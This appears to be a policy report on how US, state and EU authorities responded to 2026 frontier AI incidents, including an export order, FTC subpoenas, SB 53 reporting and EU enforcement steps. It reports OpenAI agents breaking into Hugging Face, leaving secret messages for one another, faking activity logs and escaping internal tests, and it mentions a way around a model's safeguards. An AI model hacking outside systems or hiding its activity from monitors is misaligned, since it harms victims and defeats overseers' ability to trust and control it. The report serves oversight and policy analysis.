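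The government had pulled Fable 5 from every customer over a demonstration that, by Anthropic's account, had hurt nobody. It took no comparable public action when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. There were some good reasons for the difference. The model mainly responsible was not on sale, and OpenAI had begun stopping the tests. An export order would mainly have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the model, possibly including people needed to fix it. The federal law against hacking would also be hard to apply, because it generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and OpenAI says nobody directed its agents to do so. But officials never had to decide formally whether OpenAI's own measures were enough.

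### Anthropic's research threshold

A company can also discover that its models are speeding up its own research. This harms nobody directly, but it leaves everyone else less time to prepare for the next model. If the pace of progress doubles and an agency takes six months to respond to a warning, models will by then have advanced as much as they used to in a year.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

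Five days earlier, METR had published an assessment based on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

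METR also disagreed with Anthropic about timing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. The private version still considered a lower figure more likely, so the public version was not plainly false, but it omitted how close the judgment was.

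Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought it could help other developers move faster. The fear is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could serve as instructions. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, which is more than many auditors' contracts allow. But a member of Congress who wanted to know whether the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 would have to rely on METR's judgment.

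Anthropic's policy required little of the company once it had met the threshold. In February, the company had dropped its pledge to pause development, as Semafor reported, and the version of the policy in force from 8 July relies mainly on risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviews. Anthropic voluntarily paused general releases at the end of November.

No federal agency had a duty to respond to the filing as a safety warning. Before a company goes public, the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its filings to check that investors get the information they need, not whether the company's research is safe. California receives summaries, normally every three months, of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary might mention the acceleration, but the state would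 not have to act on it.

### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

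The FTC can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A developer that advertised strong safeguards while knowing they did not work could be acting deceptively. A developer that made no such promise would be harder to act against, so enforcement that targeted only deception could encourage companies to promise less.

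Such investigations often take more than a year, and the companies can keep selling their models in the meantime. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but its settlements can be demanding. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

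| Question | Fable 5 order | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's threshold | FTC investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the trigger? | A business partner's report of a way around the safeguards | The victim's detection of the breach, then an alert at OpenAI | The company's own forecast | Possible violations of consumer law |
| Who had to report, and to whom? | Nobody | Arguably nobody | Anthropic, to investors, if the information was important to them | The companies, to the FTC, once it subpoenaed them |
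| Who decided what to do? | The Commerce Department | OpenAI | Anthropic | The FTC, with courts settling disputes |
| What could they order? | A license for access by foreigners | A halt to OpenAI's own tests and training | Limits on Anthropic's own research and releases | Documents and testimony; later, possibly, changes to products |
| What if nobody decided? | The model stayed on sale, but once restricted it stayed restricted | The tests continued | Development continued | The models stayed on sale |

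### What existing powers can reach

Export controls are the fastest of these powers, but they depend on who uses a model, not on how dangerous it is. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to every American, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's computers. Export controls can work on a model that runs on its developer's computers, since Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that they work only for physical goods that officials can track, an objection that is stronger for models that anyone can download.

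The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting information. It lets the president make companies put government orders first and answer questions about their industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one. The act does not expressly let the government ban a product because it is unsafe. A president might try to stretch the act's power to allocate scarce goods and services to cover such a ban, but a developer would have a good case for challenging that in court.

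Sanctions law looks no more promising. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that it covers more kinds of transactions than export law, including some cloud services, but that Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers.

In the hypothetical case of the biological test three weeks before a release, officials could use these powers only if they heard about the result. An order under the Defense Production Act could require developers to report such results routinely. Commerce could then send an export letter on the day the result arrived, and the developer might withhold the model from everyone, as Anthropic did. But if the developer had already verified its customers' nationality, it could release the model to Americans on schedule. The FTC could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but it would need to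 show that the release was probably unfair or deceptive, with a small and disputed experiment as its evidence. Officials would probably achieve the most by telephoning the developer, because it would remember what happened to Fable 5.

### Is improvised action arbitrary or flexible?

Critics can point to the government's treatment of Anthropic. Other models could find the same flaws, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but because they never published a standard, Anthropic could not show that it had met one, and the public could not rule spite out. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the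 government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

Improvised orders can also discourage people from sharing bad news. Amazon's researchers found a weakness that a developer would normally fix quietly, and it led to an 18-day shutdown. The next company to discover a way around a partner's safeguards may hesitate to let the government find out. A less scrupulous company might exaggerate a weakness in a rival's model. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because they know in advance how the FAA will respond.

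The case for flexibility is that it lets the government act quickly and that new models are hard to predict. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, probably would not have qualified. A law that lists known dangers may not cover new ones. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. The intervention also had some useful results, including a stronger safeguard and Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks.

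Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that one-off private orders may be the only option Commerce has unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. That is a fair defense of the officials who had to decide in June, but it is also a reason for Congress to give them a better option. Most of the criticism concerns the lack of explanation, the unequal treatment and the weak legal basis, not the speed. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. A law could let an order take effect immediately and still require officials to explain it and treat similar models alike.

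The courts may not settle whether Commerce had the power to issue its order. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. If Commerce sends another such letter, the recipient may again have only an hour or two to choose between obeying a legally doubtful order and risking penalties under export law.

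## Laws in California, New York and the EU that carry company findings to authorities

Officials can send an export letter or a subpoena only after they hear about a problem. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to send some of their own findings to a public office, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. California's process mostly ends with the report, while the EU's can lead to an order to take a model off the market.

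### What California collects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

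A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the attorney general can sue a developer that violates its framework. The developer can change the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

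Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

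Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone has been harmed. The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

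Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, it must also publish anonymized information about the reports each year. But SB 53 does not let it inspect a developer, test a model or stop a release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

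The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a company punishes an employee and the disclosure contributed to its decision, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Tech Policy Press points out that the law's definition of a covered employee leaves out contractors, outside auditors and employees who do other work. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who do other work if they report a violation.

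### The break-in that California did not count

The first major test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The hack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind of incident is a closer fit. Investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes that kind of test. The state could have argued that the faked logs were reportable. OpenAI could have replied that they did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows how a court would rule on that. Cal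 OES told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report it, Bonta could examine whether the company followed its own framework. In February, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

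### The law's first year

The Carnegie Endowment published a long study of SB 53 in November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence about AI's risks. The study calls it "a critical first step" but finds that California still needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

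The study says SB 53's approach gives public bodies the power to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify them, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this objection, since it requires no audits or inspections. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The study's contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined organizations with a stake in it. One now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the group, is now at OpenAI.

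Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's focus on disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These are good reasons to collect evidence before writing technical standards. But the public learned about the year's most important incident from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI had chosen to let in. Those investigators could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

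Fortune reported that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. On 18 November, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four experts, including Hadfield. Under these recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing from training onward and expand incident reporting. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

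These are only recommendations, and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and that a bill needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. A bill passed in 2027 without a two-thirds vote would normally take effect in 2028.

### New York and Illinois

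New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act close to SB 53 and give the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power to define more precisely what developers must report. IAPP reported that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

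New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. But the 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). A developer that took a month to determine this could still report on time. To prevent this, the department could require a preliminary report as soon as a developer has good reason to suspect an incident.

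Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It uses much the same definitions but was the first US state law to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor of their choice every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. State officials can ask for a copy of the report.

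### From a report to an order in the EU

The EU AI Act has a wider reach than the state laws. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a comparably capable model trained with less computation. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computation threshold or learning that a model will cross it.

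The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of rising force, which begin with requests for information. With the reports and alerts that can set them off, the full chain has six steps:

1. **Incident report (Article 55).** The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
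2. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.
3. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents, including the results of safety tests.
4. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code.
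5. **Measures (Article 93).** If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

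The measures are "requests" under Article 93, but the threat of a fine makes them close to orders. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. It can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The Commission still describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool. Unlike the supervisor of a failing bank, it faces no deadline for moving from a dialogue to a formal step, or from one step to the next, so its AI Office could talk to a developer for a year without taking formal action.

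The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers reportedly received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, says providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

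In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, the AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The enforcement reported so far has been limited to such requests.

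| | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027; Illinois audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| First incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual audits in Illinois only | Outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office can also test models |
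| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Strongest response to a dangerous model | A lawsuit if the developer broke the law | A lawsuit if the developer broke the law | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### What the EU leaves to private bodies

The AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the Code in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. AI developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners complained that this gave the industry too much influence. The Commission then approved the Code as an adequate way to comply.

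Signing is voluntary. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed, but Meta refused in 2025. A developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. This gives companies a reason to follow a privately drafted text without giving its drafters public power, so it avoids much of the constitutional trouble that American self-regulatory organizations face.

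Signatories must define measurable levels of systemic risk and can proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. For each model, they must send the AI Office a report explaining this judgment. They set the levels themselves, much as developers do under SB 53, but the AI Office can question a level that looks too lenient.

The Code also requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. A signatory can skip this if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become common, because few firms have the skills to do these evaluations. Signatories choose and pay their evaluators, but the Commission can appoint its own experts under Article 92 and compare their results with the evaluators'. These comparisons would help only if the Commission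 made them often enough for evaluators to expect them.

### Which breaches must developers report in the EU?

Article 3 of the AI Act lists four kinds of harm that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that causes none of these is not on the list, but the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights to another computer.

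Under the Code, a developer must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so the Code would have required a first report by 25 July. The company told the AI Office about the incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that it had to, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

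Much of the uncertainty concerns unreleased models. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, argues that this leaves a structural gap, because the models that escaped in the summer were undergoing internal tests. But one of the OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on sale about two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, while another, more capable model was unreleased. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it owed no report.

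There is also a good argument for reading the Act more broadly. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale. That duty would mean little if it began only at release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these hacks.

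A developer facing a large fine would probably object that the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches and that it excludes unreleased models. EU legislators could remove both objections by adding unauthorized access to outside systems to the definition of a serious incident and stating that the duty to report covers models under development. Until they do, the AI Office will depend partly on developers choosing to report incidents they could argue are exempt.

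### The biological test in California and the EU

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code gets the worrying biological result three weeks before it plans to release the model in California and the EU.

Under California law, the result is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt, no one has lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived its developer. The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines therefore do not apply. Staff already use the model, so the company might mention the result in its next summary for Cal OES, but that summary covers only risks from internal use and might not be due for months. Otherwise, the state would learn about the result when the company published its transparency report, which it can do on the day of release. The company could remove details that might help someone make a weapon.

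The company's own framework might prevent the release. If the framework requires well-tested safeguards, which this model lacks, releasing the model on schedule would break SB 53, and the attorney general could sue. But the lawsuit would probably come after the release, and the penalty could be far less than the company would lose by waiting. The company could also weaken the framework before the release and publish its reasons afterwards.

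The employee who ran the test could get the result to the state faster by calling the attorney general the same day, and would probably qualify for whistleblower protection. The attorney general could question the company or pass the report to the federal government, where the Commerce Department might send another export letter. This would depend on the employee having the courage to report and on both governments being willing to act, and the Trump administration and California disagree sharply about AI.

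In the EU, the AI Office should already know about the model, because the developer had to notify it of the training run. The biological result is not a serious incident under the Act or the Code, so the developer has no duty to report it within days. But the developer must explain in its report on the model why it considers the risk acceptable, and the AI Office should receive that report by the time the model goes on sale. An outside evaluator may also have tested the model.

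If the AI Office heard earlier, through its new whistleblower channel or a dialogue with the developer, it could ask for the volunteers' results and test the model. The scientific panel could issue an alert if someone had told its members. An evaluation that began two weeks before release might still not finish in time, and the developer would not have to wait for it. The EU does not require approval before release, so, as in California, the model goes on sale if officials do nothing.

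The two systems differ most in what the authorities could do next. California could punish the developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but SB 53 would not let the state withdraw a model whose developer had followed every rule. The Commission could order new safeguards or remove the model from the EU market because of the danger itself. Such an order would not stop sales in the United States, where someone could still use the model to help release a pathogen that spread to Europe.

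## Designing the steps from a company finding to state action

In both California and the EU, the model from the biological test goes on sale unless somebody acts. Most of the ten cases work the same way. Where a case covers several bodies, bills or events, the table describes the one in brackets.

| Case | What is the trigger? | Who reports, and to whom? | Who decides? | What may they order? | What if nobody decides? |
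|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Inspection findings, or lost confidence in the company | The company sends the NRC data; INPO tells the company and its insurer | The NRC | Anything from extra inspections to a shutdown | A running plant keeps running |
| Aviation | Evidence that a design is unsafe | The manufacturer's delegated engineers, to the FAA | The FAA | Repairs, a production cap or a grounding | A new design cannot carry passengers; an approved one keeps flying |
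| Supervised self-regulation (FINRA) | A broken rule or too little capital | The firm, to FINRA | FINRA, then the SEC on appeal | Fines, bans and expulsion | The firm keeps trading, unless its capital is too low |
| Banking | Capital below a fixed level | The bank, to its supervisor | The supervisor; the FDIC must agree to a delay | Limits on growth, new managers or closure | Restrictions apply automatically and a deadline for closure runs |
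| Licensed verifiers (SB 813) | An adverse audit | Verifiers need not report findings to the state | The developer | The state can suspend a verifier but not a model | The developer can release the model |
| SRO for AI (Thomas) | A failed test | Thomas does not specify | The SRO, with appeals to an agency and the courts | More tests or monitoring; the agency can suspend a model | A model without a pass stays off the market |
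| Public agency (FRONTIER Act) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier, to Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction | The developer can release the model |
| White House accord | A problem that the company's own controls catch | The internal team and the auditor, to a board committee | The company | Outsiders can order nothing | The developer can release the model |
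| Interventions of 2026 (Fable 5) | A business partner's report | Nobody had to report | The Commerce Department | A license for access by foreigners | The model stays on sale, but restrictions last until Commerce lifts them |
| State and EU laws | Usually harm; in the EU, also a worrying evaluation | The developer, to Cal OES or the AI Office | A court in California; the Commission in the EU | Penalties in California; withdrawal in the EU | The model stays on sale |

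The company usually knows about a problem first, but the cases differ in whether it must tell anyone with the power to act. A bank's supervisor routinely sees its capital ratio, but under the accord a finding might go no further than a committee of the company's own board.

Only three of the cases default to caution when no one acts. A new airliner and a model under Thomas's plan must both pass review before launch, and a failing bank faces automatic restrictions based on its capital ratio. Frontier AI has no equivalent of that ratio yet, and no US law requires developers to pass a safety test before release.

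Agencies also differ in the range of orders they can issue. The NRC can tighten its response in stages, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department had few options between a telephone call and the Fable 5 order.

### Why persuasion needs a strong sanction behind it

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, made the classic argument for having many steps in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They describe an "enforcement pyramid". At its wide base, where most cases end, the regulator tries to persuade the company. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's license and finally revokes it.

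The idea grew out of Braithwaite's interviews and observations in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He found that the same managers sometimes acted for profit and sometimes out of a sense of duty. Companies exploit a regulator that only persuades, but one that relies mostly on punishment insults people who meant to comply and spends its time in court. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to cooperate until a company cheats, then punish it promptly, and forgive it once it complies. The political scientist John Scholz had already reached the same rule through game theory, assuming that companies care only about costs.

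A regulator whose only sanction is drastic can rarely use it. If an agency can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the station can ignore the threat when its offense is minor, because it knows the public would not accept a shutdown. Milder sanctions are more credible. Increasingly severe sanctions also discourage stalling, because a company that negotiates for months faces a harsher penalty instead of saving money. But a company that can afford every fine has little reason to cooperate unless the regulator can also impose something worse than fines.

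Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* draws on a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. It included the central bank, which could take over other banks, and a broadcasting tribunal whose style a lawyer called "regulation by raised eyebrows". The data were not enough to tell whether these agencies achieved more than the others. Companies may have obeyed them out of respect for their powers, or the agencies may have been soft.

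The nuclear industry offers more direct support. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair 2017), citing Rees's book on INPO, describes how INPO turned to the NRC after five years of frustration with plants that would not improve. Because the two bodies kept in touch, the pressure could rise in steps from peer criticism to the threat of closure. INPO's record on Peach Bottom contains no mention of such a warning before the shutdown. A pyramid with a private base and a public top therefore needs a rule for when the private body must hand a case to the public one.

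OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 soon after the Fable 5 order, which also fits the theory. But a company that complies for fear of an unpredictable shutdown learns little about what to do next time.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. The base is self-regulation, and the second level is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write rules that the state can enforce. The third level is government rules with discretionary punishment, and the top is government rules with automatic punishment. The accord is at the base, California's SB 53 is close to the second level, the FRONTIER Act would be on the third, and the bank capital rules are near the top. On this theory, companies would take the accord more seriously if Congress made clear what would count as failure and what law would follow.

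### When there is no time to climb

Gunningham and Sinclair favor graduated enforcement, except where there is a serious risk of "imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage". If a model could help someone release a pathogen and the regulator began with a friendly letter, the release might happen before the regulator could take a stronger step. Baldwin and Black (2007) make the same objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* and add two more. It is hard to return to milder measures after a harsh sanction, because the sanction can spoil the relationship on which persuasion depends. Companies also often respond more to their competitors than to their regulator, which is true of AI developers.

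The pyramid also suits frontier AI poorly because it escalates in response to a company's defiance, and a model can be dangerous even when its developer has behaved perfectly. A developer that tests carefully and reports a bad result at once deserves no punishment, but its model may still need to stay off the market. The law could use the evidence of danger to decide whether people may use the model, and consider the developer's conduct only when deciding on a penalty. A temporary hold would then carry no blame, so officials could start with one without ruining a cooperative relationship.

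Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that regulators like the pyramid partly because it supports the professional autonomy they want. Their preference is a reason for caution, because officials used such autonomy to delay action at Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX. At least the first steps should have triggers that officials cannot ignore.

### What should count as a warning

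Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Most of them would work within one country too:

1. **Cause.** Did AI help cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does the law exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. **Immediate danger.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the case escalates before anyone confirms harm.
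4. **Pattern.** Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach the top two of five levels of severity?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that other systems share?

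An incident can lead to escalation, an alert or no response. The team applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, as in a tabletop exercise, and asked what evidence would have been available at each point. It then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed.

The team escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two, and discarded three. It immediately escalated a case in which hackers linked to China had used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure. In another case, users of xAI's Grok had made sexualized deepfakes at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. No single image would have qualified, but the fourth criterion allowed the team to judge them as a group. A platform for AI agents had also exposed 1.5 million access tokens. The exposure caused little harm, but the team issued an alert because it was a near miss.

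This is an early test. The people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results, and they did not measure how often the criteria would raise false alarms. The deepfake result depended on judgment, because the harm did not reach the required severity in any single category. The team also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. They excluded it because AI had not helped cause the attack, but a rule meant to get companies to warn the authorities should probably cover it.

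The test is more persuasive as a criticism of existing laws. SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require reports only after harm occurs, but a developer that sees its model help a user with a weapon usually cannot see what the user does next. The people who see the harm may not know that a model was involved. The World Health Organization's regulations set a better rule for public health by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

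Even the third criterion would miss the hypothetical biological result, because Gomez and colleagues apply it to help a model gives in actual use, not in a laboratory test. A simple extension, modelled on the smallpox rule, would have developers report any result that crossed their own published thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Although such results are not rare, there are so few developers that an agency could cope with the reports.

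Some harms occur continuously, so there is no single moment at which to report them. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts each week. An alarm triggered by any case of such harm would go off constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and raising the alarm when the rate jumps, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to use the same definitions and counting methods.

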